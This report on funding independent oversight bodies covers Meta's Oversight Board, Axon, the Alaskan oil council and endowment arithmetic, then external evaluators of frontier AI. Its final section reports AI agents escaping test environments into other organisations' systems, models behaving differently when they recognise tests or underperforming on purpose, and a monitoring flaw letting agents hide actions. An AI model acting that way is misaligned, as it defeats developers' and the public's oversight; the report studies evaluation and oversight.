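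More sponsors would make the Board less dependent on Meta. One option in the negotiations was for the trust to create a new body to serve other platforms. The trust's purpose already covers platforms that Meta doesn't own, and any American company could offer it money. But the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company or to move the trust's money to another trust with a similar purpose. Meta can therefore refuse to pay and also block some of the ways the Board could operate without its support.

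### Why independence shrinks as the money runs down

Suppose a board costs $30 million a year and its trust holds $150 million. The trust can fund the board for five years, which is longer than a three-year term, so a new member can rule against the company without risking their pay. Four years later, only $30 million is left. The board now makes every ruling while the company is deciding whether to renew the funding, and the staff know that their jobs depend on the decision. This puts pressure on the board even if the company never threatens anyone.

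By this measure, the Oversight Board was already vulnerable in May 2026, because its funding was secure for about two and a half years, less than one full term.

The usual reply is that withdrawing would damage the company's reputation, because people would suspect it had something to hide if it created a board, praised its independence and then closed it after an unwelcome ruling. Meta's behaviour gives this some support. It could have let the money run out after the Board's criticism in April 2025, but it provided more a year later.

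But reputation protects the Board much less against gradual cuts. Closing the Board would make headlines around the world, while a smaller top-up followed by a few layoffs attracts much less attention. Meta can also give an ordinary reason for a cut. Platformer attributes the pressure on the Board's budget to Meta's changing priorities and its need to save money for AI infrastructure, not to any particular ruling, and that may well be true.

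How much damage a company's reputation suffers from weakening its board also depends on whose opinion the company cares about. Many people saw Meta's changes of January 2025 as an attempt to please conservatives and the incoming Trump administration, who wanted less moderation. A company trying to please them might lose little by weakening a board that defends moderation. Concern for reputation probably helps explain why the Oversight Board still exists, but it hasn't kept the Board's funding at its earlier level.

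A company could reduce the problem by adding money while the trust still has several years' worth left, on a schedule the company can't change. Meta could also give up its power to dismiss trustees, since the agreement lets it permanently give up any of its powers. A permanent endowment would remove the need for top-ups but would cost much more at the start.

### Google's council and Axon's board

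Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and closed it about a week later. The council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Two appointments were controversial and led to petitions inside Google, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Schuett and colleagues conclude that the choice of first members can threaten a board's survival, and they recommend leaving that choice to a separate committee with enough time and expertise, as Meta did.

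Google controlled both the appointments and the council's existence, so it could end the whole project at once when the appointments became embarrassing. A trust would have let the council survive long enough to replace the disputed members, if its rules allowed that, though it wouldn't have improved Google's original choices.

Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board lasted about three years. Axon's directors appointed the board's first members. Members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 for a year with the usual two meetings. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

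The members of Axon's board had little income to lose by resigning. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work, which makes it easier to recruit experts but means they would lose more money by resigning. A board can attract attention by resigning together, but only once. Later in 2022, Axon created a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

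Axon and Meta each made one of their most important decisions in their board's field without asking the board, although Meta's board had far more money and legal protection than Axon's. An IRB doesn't have this problem, because researchers need its approval before they start. A company could give its board a similar right by signing a contract that lists the decisions it must submit in advance and the information it must provide. Schuett and colleagues point out that even a binding contract can't force a company to obey, since the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking it. The contract would at least have to make that liability large enough to matter to a company of Meta's size.

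## What a long-term annuity would cost and secure

Meta decides every few years how much to add to the Oversight Board's trust. A sponsor could instead promise an annuity lasting decades or forever. For an audit body that spends $50 million a year, a 20-year annuity would cost about $680 million today and a permanent one about $1.25 billion, if the body's costs rose no faster than inflation.

Two much smaller American bodies had funding promises of very different lengths. A council in Alaska that watches an oil terminal has a contract that lasts as long as the oil does. A group in New Mexico that reviewed a nuclear waste site closed after its federal funding ended.

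### A contract for the life of a pipeline

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil into Prince William Sound in 1989, local people set up the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC) to monitor the oil industry. Its 18 member organisations include communities affected by the spill and groups representing Alaska Natives, fishing, tourism and conservation, according to PWSRCAC's *Request for Proposals*.

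In February 1990 the council signed a contract with Alyeska, which runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the Valdez terminal where tankers load the oil. Alyeska must fund the council for as long as oil flows through the pipeline and give it access to its facilities. Alyeska has no right to "any degree of control" over how the council forms or operates, according to PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*. Later, in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, Congress required citizens' councils for Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet. Congress had identified complacency among oil companies and regulators as a root cause of the spill, according to PWSRCAC's *About the Council*.

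The council started with $2 million a year. In the year to June 2025 Alyeska paid it $4.28 million, 97 per cent of its income, according to PWSRCAC's *Financial Statements*. The payment rises with consumer prices, and the two sides periodically review its level. American prices have risen about 2.4-fold since 1990, so the original $2 million is equivalent to about $4.8 million today. The contract has kept the council going for more than 35 years, but the budget buys somewhat less than it did at the start.

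Alyeska can't withhold payment over a report it dislikes, but it has challenged how the council spends the money. In 2000 an arbitration panel agreed with Alyeska that the contract covered comments on the terminal and the tankers, and generally not on the pipeline's own spill response plan. A second dispute began when the council commissioned a $25,000 study of how profitable Alaskan oil was. *Prince William Sound RCAC sues Alyeska* (Nelson, 2005) reports that Alyeska said the council was free to do the study but not to use Alyeska's money for it. The council replied that Alyeska had given economic reasons for some of its decisions, so the council had a right to examine the economics.

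The study cost less than 1 per cent of the $2.8 million that Alyeska was then paying each year. The council could have taken the matter to private arbitration, but in May 2005 it sued Alyeska in a state court so that the public could follow the argument. Under the contract, the council may not use Alyeska's money for most lawsuits against the company, but it may for disputes over the contract itself. Alyeska was therefore apparently going to pay for the case against it, according to Nelson.

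Alyeska can also audit how the council carries out the contract. After an audit covering the 2010 financial year, the two sides reached a settlement that requires the council's executive director and financial manager to check its compliance every year, according to PWSRCAC (2024). It is fair for a sponsor to check that its money is spent as the contract requires, but a hostile company could use the same right to keep a small staff busy defending their spending.

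### What the council has done with the money

Much of the council's work is routine. For the 2025 financial year it budgeted $80,000 to review plans for preventing and cleaning up spills, and $150,460 for an environmental monitoring programme it began in 1993, according to PWSRCAC. It treats its reports as public information. It can't fine Alyeska or close the terminal, so its influence depends on persuading the company, regulators and politicians.

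Its dispute over the terminal's oil tanks is an example. Each tank can hold about twice as much oil as the Exxon Valdez spilled. An asphalt liner beneath the tanks is meant to keep leaks from reaching the sea, and the council and the City of Valdez want Alyeska to replace it, or at least inspect all of it and repair it. The city says that inspectors have examined only 1 per cent of the liner in 48 years and found holes in that part. Replacing the liner would be a huge job because it covers 50 acres under several feet of soil and gravel. Alyeska expects a major spill there about once in 100,000 years, according to Alaska Public Media's *Dispute over Valdez oil terminal spill response plan continues* (2025).

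The terminal's record is too short to test that estimate. A comprehensive inspection would provide much better evidence by showing the condition of the liner. In October 2025 the state had not fully approved a plan for that inspection, and the city's appeal was before an administrative judge.

A watchdog that needed Alyeska's approval for next year's budget would have had a good reason to drop such an expensive demand. The council has kept pressing, so the contract seems to protect its freedom to speak. It is much harder to tell whether the council has prevented any spills, because tanker safety rules and industry practices have also changed since 1989, and there is no identical port without a council to compare with Valdez.

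### Why two cases can't settle the matter

New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group reviewed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where the federal government buries radioactive waste from its nuclear weapons programme deep underground. The group closed in 2004 after its federal funding ended. The plant stayed open, and some of the waste will remain dangerous for thousands of years.

Several things besides a better contract could have helped the Alaskan council survive. A private company pays the council, while the New Mexico group depended on the same government that owned the waste site. The council also has a federal law behind it and 18 organisations that would object if it closed. The New Mexico group's closure does not show that the government was punishing it for its findings, since governments also end funding to save money or because they think a job is done.

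Survival is also a poor measure of success, because a body could last for decades without troubling anyone or close after doing what its founders wanted. To learn how much a long-term funding commitment helps, researchers would need to compare many bodies with different funding terms and measure how accurate and candid each one was.

### The price of 20 years, and of for ever

The council's contract is a promise of future payments with no capital behind it. If Alyeska stopped paying, the council's net assets of $1.6 million would cover less than five months of spending. An endowment avoids this problem because the sponsor hands over the capital at the start.

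Its price depends partly on the real return, which is what the investments earn after inflation. At a real return of 4 per cent, a fund needs $48.1 million today to pay a $50 million bill in a year's time. It needs only $22.8 million today for the same bill in 20 years, because that money has longer to grow. Adding up the amounts for all 20 bills gives about $680 million. In general, the price P of n yearly payments of C, each at the end of the year, is

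P = C × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r

where r is the real return. If the payments never end, the formula becomes

P = C / r

so $50 million a year for ever costs 50 / 0.04, or $1,250 million. The fund then spends only its returns and keeps its capital. A permanent promise costs less than twice as much as a 20-year one, because the extra $570 million would itself grow to $1.25 billion over those 20 years. By the same formula, an endowment of about $107 million could replace Alyeska's payments to the Alaskan council for good.

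These prices assume that the body's costs rise only with inflation. An auditor of a fast-growing industry may have more to inspect every year, and has to compete with that industry for staff. If costs start at C and grow at a rate g above inflation, the price is

P = C × {[(1 + g) / (1 + r)]ⁿ − 1} / (g − r)

If costs grow by 10 per cent a year, covering 20 years takes about $1.7 billion, and the final year alone costs $306 million in today's money. No endowment, however large, can permanently cover costs that grow faster than its returns.

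The table gives the price in billions of dollars for a body that costs $50 million in its first year.

| Real return | 20 years, level costs | For ever, level costs | 20 years, costs growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 1.67 | 1.95 |
| 4% | 0.68 | 1.25 | 1.73 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.54 |

The rate of return matters most for a permanent endowment, which costs two and a half times as much at a 2 per cent return as at 5 per cent. For a 20-year fund, growth in costs matters much more than the return. A sponsor that underestimates this growth buys far less security than it expected. If costs grew by 10 per cent a year, the $1.25 billion permanent endowment would run out in the 17th year, and the $680 million 20-year fund in the 11th.

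Investment returns also vary from year to year. If the $680 million fund lost 30 per cent in its first year and earned 4 per cent a year after that, it could pay only 11 full years of bills. Trustees can reduce this risk by buying government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, but these usually earn less than shares are expected to, so the sponsor has to put in more at the start.

### What yearly renewal does to an auditor

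Suppose the sponsor decides every year whether to renew the funding, with a 10 per cent chance of refusal each time. If the decisions are independent, the chance of 20 renewals in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The body is more likely than not to lose its funding by the seventh decision.

The 10 per cent annual chance that a sponsor refuses to pay is an assumption, and it is clearly too high for some sponsors. American nuclear companies have paid for INPO since 1979, and at that rate INPO would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting this long. These companies get something they want from INPO, but a sponsor that would prefer to have no auditor is much more likely to refuse.

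The risk of refusal may also depend on what the auditor reports. If it were 5 per cent after a mild report and 40 per cent after a harsh one, an auditor that never published a harsh report would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. One that published a harsh report every fourth year would have a chance of less than 4 per cent. Auditors can work this out, which gives them a reason to be lenient. An annuity removes that reason, and this may be a greater benefit than keeping the body open.

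A sponsor that guarantees payments for 20 years gives up the option to stop. The guaranteed payments are worth $680 million today. If the sponsor instead had a 10 per cent chance of refusing to pay each year, and never resumed after refusing, its expected payments over the same period would be worth about $304 million. The difference covers years in which the sponsor would otherwise have stopped paying, and the auditor might have been doing bad work in some of them.

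Longer grants are a cheaper compromise. A body with five-year grants faces four renewal decisions in 20 years, rather than the 20 it would face with annual grants. If the chance of refusal were still 10 per cent each time, it would have a 66 per cent chance of getting through all four. But this gain disappears if the sponsor's reasons for leaving build up between decisions, because the chance of refusal after five years would then be about 41 per cent. Five-year grants therefore help most when a sponsor's anger passes quickly.

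### A plan to endow an AI institute

INPO, the IAEA, the PCAOB and HEI all get most of their money from dues, levies or grants. In March 2026 Scott Wallsten proposed an endowment for a new institution. He is president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, but was writing in a personal capacity.

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a research centre with 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. It would study questions such as whether AI companies' safety policies restrain them, and when regulation makes things worse. It would have no access to private models or data, so it would not be an audit body. But it would publish findings that might annoy the companies, so funding it raises many of the same problems as funding an audit body.

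The leading AI companies could endow the centre with $250 million, held in an irrevocable trust with an independent board. Wallsten argues that this would be a negligible fraction of what the companies are worth, and that they would all suffer if the public lost confidence in AI after a preventable failure. He may be right about their common interest, but each company would benefit from the centre whether or not it contributed. A compulsory levy avoids this problem.

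Wallsten says that $250 million would fund the centre in perpetuity, assuming that it could spend 5 per cent of its endowment each year. At a real return of 4 per cent, the endowment could pay only $10 million a year for ever. If the centre spent $12 million a year, adjusted for inflation, the money would run out in the 46th year. The centre would need an endowment of $300 million to spend that much permanently.

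He is more cautious in his budget than in his main argument. He assumes no income from an endowment, and recommends a mixture of donations, government research grants, membership fees and some endowment income. He cites the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, as a warning. Its founders hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but four decades later it was running on $9 million to $11 million a year, with repeated deficits.

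He also lists several reasons why his plan might be wrong:

- Regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals, and a body that studies regulation may encourage more of it.
- AI may be too mixed up with ordinary computing for anyone to govern it separately.
- Governments may do better to adapt arrangements that already exist, such as those for aviation.
- Several linked bodies may work better than one.
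- AI may be a problem that no institution can solve, and the lack of a clear definition may mean there is no single problem to study.

All of these are about whether the world needs the centre, not about the endowment. Wallsten replies that an unnecessary centre would waste roughly $12 million a year, while lacking a necessary one could cost much more. That comparison fits a yearly grant, which a donor can stop. With an irrevocable endowment, the donors commit the whole $250 million before anyone knows whether the centre is useful. Wallsten wants a way to wind the centre down, which could reduce the waste, but only if the trust's rules let the trustees spend the remaining money on something better.

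Charitable foundations are another possible sponsor. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, ask foundations to pay for an international body immediately, because governments may take years to agree on a permanent one. Harris and Deb estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. An endowment to fund a body costing $50 million a year for 20 years would have to be nearly seven times the amount given for governance and policy. Foundations would have to give far more than they did in those years, or support something much smaller.

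### A fixed sum or a share of revenue

A sponsor could also promise a percentage of an industry's revenue. If AI companies had revenue of $47 billion a year, a charge of 0.1 per cent would raise $47 million. The auditor's income would grow with the industry, which would help cover rising costs, and nobody would have to raise $1.7 billion at the start.

A levy on an industry's output raises less money when the industry shrinks. A surcharge on crude oil helps pay for Alaska's state division for preventing and responding to oil spills. From early 2014, officials showed legislators that falling oil production was reducing this income. The division used money from settlements and penalties until it ran out, then faced a projected shortfall of $7 million a year. Without a new source of money, it would have had to cut its staff by about 40 per cent, according to PWSRCAC's *State of Alaska’s oil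 spill prevention and response funding unsustainable*. The citizens' council watches the same industry, but its payment from Alyeska doesn't depend on how much oil flows, as long as some does.

Risk doesn't necessarily fall with revenue. An ageing terminal can become more likely to leak as its owner earns less and has less to spend on repairs. A struggling AI company might likewise cut its safety staff as its payments to the auditor fall.

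A percentage also gives the auditor a stake in the industry's sales. If its report led a company to withdraw a product earning $5 billion a year, a 0.1 per cent charge would bring in $5 million a year less. A rule could limit both problems by setting the payment at a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, or 0.1 per cent of revenue, whichever was larger. The auditor would then have a secure minimum, but could still lose income above it if its criticism reduced a product's sales. Basing the charge on average revenue over several past years would delay that loss.

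### The danger of holding developers' shares

AI companies may find it easier to give shares than cash, but an endowment of shares would create a conflict of interest that a cash endowment avoids. If a $1.25 billion endowment consisted entirely of one developer's shares, and a critical audit cut their price by 20 per cent, the audit body would lose $250 million, or five years' budget. The gift would then give the company more influence over the auditor than a yearly fee would, even though it was irrevocable.

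The trust could remedy this by selling the shares on a schedule fixed when it receives them, which would leave the trustees no choice about dates. The auditors may know about a serious fault before investors do, so trustees who chose to sell just before the report came out might break the law on insider trading. Even if they had known nothing, few people would believe them. The trust would also have to avoid buying the developers' shares later, including through index funds.

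Shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell, and the company may have a say in who buys them. The company could promise cash in instalments instead, but the audit body would then depend on the company staying solvent, as the Alaskan council depends on Alyeska.

### Choosing trustees and ending the payments

An endowment moves much of the sponsor's power to the trustees who control the money. Wallsten proposes that donors have no board seats, no veto and no way to take the money back, that trustees serve staggered terms, and that conflict-of-interest rules be public. He thinks Meta's trust is the best existing model for independent funding, but Meta appoints its trustees. His rules don't clearly forbid this, so a donor without a seat could still appoint a friend to the board.

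Wallsten recognises that founders have the most influence at the beginning, when they choose the first board and write its rules. Yet under his plan, two or three AI companies and one or two foundations would pay a small sum to set up the board. The centre would then spend its first two years producing research while trying to raise the endowment, when it would have the most to lose by offending a possible donor. A sponsor could reduce this pressure by making a binding promise of the full endowment before the first report.

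Trustees could also be chosen by the people a disaster would harm. The communities and fishing groups in the Alaskan council have no obvious reason to excuse a leaking tank. Even so, in a January letter to a state senator, the council, then calling itself the Regional Citizens Advisory Committee (1990), described its formation as a joint effort by Alyeska and local citizens. For a technology that could harm people everywhere, it is less clear which groups should choose the trustees. Several separate institutions could each appoint one trustee, so that a sponsor would have to win over most of them to control the board.

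The trust's rules must also specify when the payments end. In Alaska, they end when oil stops flowing through the pipeline, so the council has a financial interest in the pipeline staying open, even though it may one day have to argue that part of the system is unsafe. Spilled oil in the soil around the terminal could also remain a danger after the payments end. When the contract ends, the council must return any unspent money to Alyeska. Under the same rule, an endowment's donor would get money back if the audit body closed. It would be safer for the remaining money to go to another organisation that does similar work.

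### Keeping a guaranteed body competent and honest

The staff of a body that nobody can defund may become lazy, hire their friends, or keep checking an old danger after a worse one has appeared. Wallsten wants outside reviewers with no stake in the centre's survival or in winning the contract for the next review. If its research has not informed a single policy, regulation or company decision after five years, he would redesign or close the centre.

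That test suits a research centre better than an audit body. An auditor may find little to change because the company is behaving well, and it shouldn't have to invent faults to prove its worth. A better test would measure the auditor's accuracy, using back-checks like those in Gujarat and false entries planted in records with the audited company's agreement.

The trustees could then guarantee funding for auditing without guaranteeing it to one organisation. If two reviews in a row found too many false passes, the trustees would use the same endowment to hire a different auditor. This keeps some of the discipline of yearly renewal, but the decision to replace the auditor depends on accuracy, and the audited company has no part in it. The trustees could still abuse this power by choosing reviewers who would give the result they wanted. Publishing the reviews in full would make that harder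 to hide.

Money also gives little protection to an organisation that another body can close. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI and other large risks, closed in 2024 even though, according to Wallsten, its funding had not disappeared. The university faculty that housed it had stopped it from raising money in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023. The institute blamed administrative friction, while some accounts also mention controversies about its director. Wallsten therefore wants his centre to be a separate legal body outside any university.

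His centre could work from public information, but an auditor needs access to the company. Even a company that couldn't cut its auditor's budget could refuse to hand over records, delay visits or stop answering questions. The Alaskan contract covers access to Alyeska's facilities as well as money. An endowed AI auditor would need a similar contract with every company it inspected, or a law giving it the right to enter.

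## Outside evaluators of frontier AI

The organisations that test the most capable AI models generally have no legal right to enter the companies that build them. The developer invites them in, decides what they can see and usually reviews what they publish. For several years, most of this work was short tests just before a model's release. After a series of safety incidents in the summer of 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees.

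These embedded evaluators could learn much more than earlier testers did. But the agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 fell short of what it had promised, and Anthropic's first choice was a consulting firm that it pays and does other business with.

### From informal tests to written contracts

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center looked for signs that the model could seek power. The team is now METR, a Californian non-profit. It tested several early versions but not the final one, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems. The testers also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a particular task). A model that fails at a dangerous task may manage it after fine-tuning. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version with fine-tuning.

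Some people mistook METR's tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude for an audit, but METR clarified that they were informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, even if it discovered a serious danger. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence a release.

OpenAI arranged much broader testing for GPT-5 in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups assessed how well the model could hack, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and work alone for long periods. Some tested versions without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a request may still be capable of carrying it out. Others could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering,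 which can reveal whether it is underperforming on purpose.

OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts with evaluators. The evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research, and test results from unreleased models counted as OpenAI's confidential information. One extract also made the contract's terms confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed reports to protect confidential information and check the facts. Checking facts is reasonable, but a company with a right of approval can block a report without showing that anything in it is wrong. Another extract let researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval, but by then it would be too late to influence the release.

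The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists three purposes for outside testing in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders can check how a developer ran its own tests, test the model with different methods, or supply skills that the developer lacks. The Forum leaves developers to choose when to bring in an outsider and how deep the assessment goes. All three kinds of work can help a company find its mistakes, even if the public never hears about them.

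### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR, the best-known evaluator, says it has not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. These commitments may cover several years. Spread over three years, they would give METR about $24 million a year, less than double its 2024 contributions. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

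METR admits that it still has conflicts of interest. Developers give it access to unreleased models and free use of others, which would otherwise be expensive. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In an appeal for funds, METR said it was open to donations from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. In a stricter disclosure, which NPR cites, METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees.

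Evaluators can also have non-financial ties to developers. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR also recruits researchers who might otherwise work for the developers, and the KPMG leak showed that the hope of a job at the inspected firm can corrupt an inspection.

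Several other organisations do similar work:

- Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend.
- Transluce is a non-profit AI research group. Its head of governance also chairs an industry group for evaluators.
- Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems.
- SecureBio is a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology.
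- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so taxpayers fund it. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.
- Commercial evaluators include Vals AI, a startup that announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.

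The British institute doesn't need developers' money, but it relies on their cooperation. Its agreement with OpenAI, for example, is voluntary. Private evaluators may need both money and cooperation from developers. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline it. The company says that this compensation never depends on the results.

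That rule is sensible but leaves most of the conflict of interest in place, since a developer can still hire someone else next time, as Gujarat's factories could. If no law requires it to hire an evaluator, it can also choose not to.

### Why a few days aren't enough

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to test Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its public release in September 2026. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit that schedule, but then got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

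SecureBio's experience seems to be common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the short notice on the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that insists on more time risks getting no access, and the company can still release the model.

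Short tests are especially likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 300 tests has a 26 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). It takes about 3,000 tests to raise the chance to 95 per cent. If the public then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would do something dangerous in about 1,000 of them. Computers can run thousands of tests quickly, but people still have to design good ones and interpret the results.

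Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Running more tests therefore won't help if the model recognises them.

The argument for letting evaluators work inside a company is strong because they can study records of what a model did during training or ordinary use by employees, when it had less reason to think it was being tested. They could also ask why the developer trained it in a particular way. Even then, their findings may not carry over to new situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. He still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve some longer-term goal.

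### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator who tested a model for four days and one who spent a year inside the company could both report finding no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence each report deserves.

| Level | What the auditor examines and relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one AI system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Peak of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
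| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same broad range, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its AI systems do inside the company. At the first level, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitoring system and test a copy. At the second, the auditor might also read the code, question staff and check whether every team uses the system. At the highest level, the auditor would have to establish that the company wasn't hiding any unmonitored AI systems. IAEA inspectors faced the same difficulty with Iraq's secret weapons programme.

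A high level of assurance can't last long without further checks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and a fresh review after a major release or serious incident. Automated checks would cover the rest. Auditors should list the assumptions behind each conclusion, which should lapse when one of them stops being true.

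They propose conflict-of-interest rules under which auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving to or from a job in the industry, and standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### The incidents of July 2026 and the pledges that followed

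In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a report on the incident and brought in two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to write an independent one.

The outside investigators first had two days on site and later got four more, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analysis often left out key details or was overconfident or wrong. METR took no payment for the work.

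METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had much deeper access than METR had to GPT-4, because they could read internal code and talk to some of the technical staff.

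OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this and had given OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, other large developers also agreed to work with outside evaluators under the voluntary White House accord, but not necessarily to give them the same access as employees.

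Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. They can then verify whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic also admits that nobody has yet set standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

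### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than five times the total of METR's commitments, though some of it may not pay for evaluations of Anthropic. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because it considers the matter urgent, but it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

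Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint group to help other companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). A damaging report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that neither company had addressed this possible conflict in its press release about the evaluations.

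On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, published a letter about what would make embedded evaluators meaningfully independent. At a minimum, they said, frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Accenture doesn't meet the second condition because of the joint business group. Anthropic's direct payments would violate the third only if they depended on the findings.

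After Enron, American law banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, but no comparable law applies to AI evaluators.

Anthropic has some reasonable arguments for choosing Accenture. The firm is very large, so it can supply more people than the small non-profits can, and losing one client would hurt it less. Arthur Andersen was also large, though, and that didn't keep it strict with Enron. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the partnership isn't exclusive: Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. A second evaluator could expose a mistake that the first had missed or ignored, provided it could see the same evidence.

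Anthropic is discussing a pilot with METR, for which METR would use its own funding. METR is already investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Within weeks of Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that he worried OpenAI would cut corners on safety in private. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

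Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information that matters for safety. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom, and whether they had permission.

The dismissals could weaken evaluations even if OpenAI was right to make them. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers had been closely involved in METR's report on Hugging Face. Other employees may now avoid evaluators, or give only answers that managers have approved, for fear of being dismissed too. A developer could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish them for honest answers within those limits.

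### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four evaluators:

- Apollo will send six researchers for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They will check whether training encouraged this, whether tough tests provoke it, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.
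- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system, but the two hadn't yet agreed on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are good enough. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study how the results affect decisions about releases.
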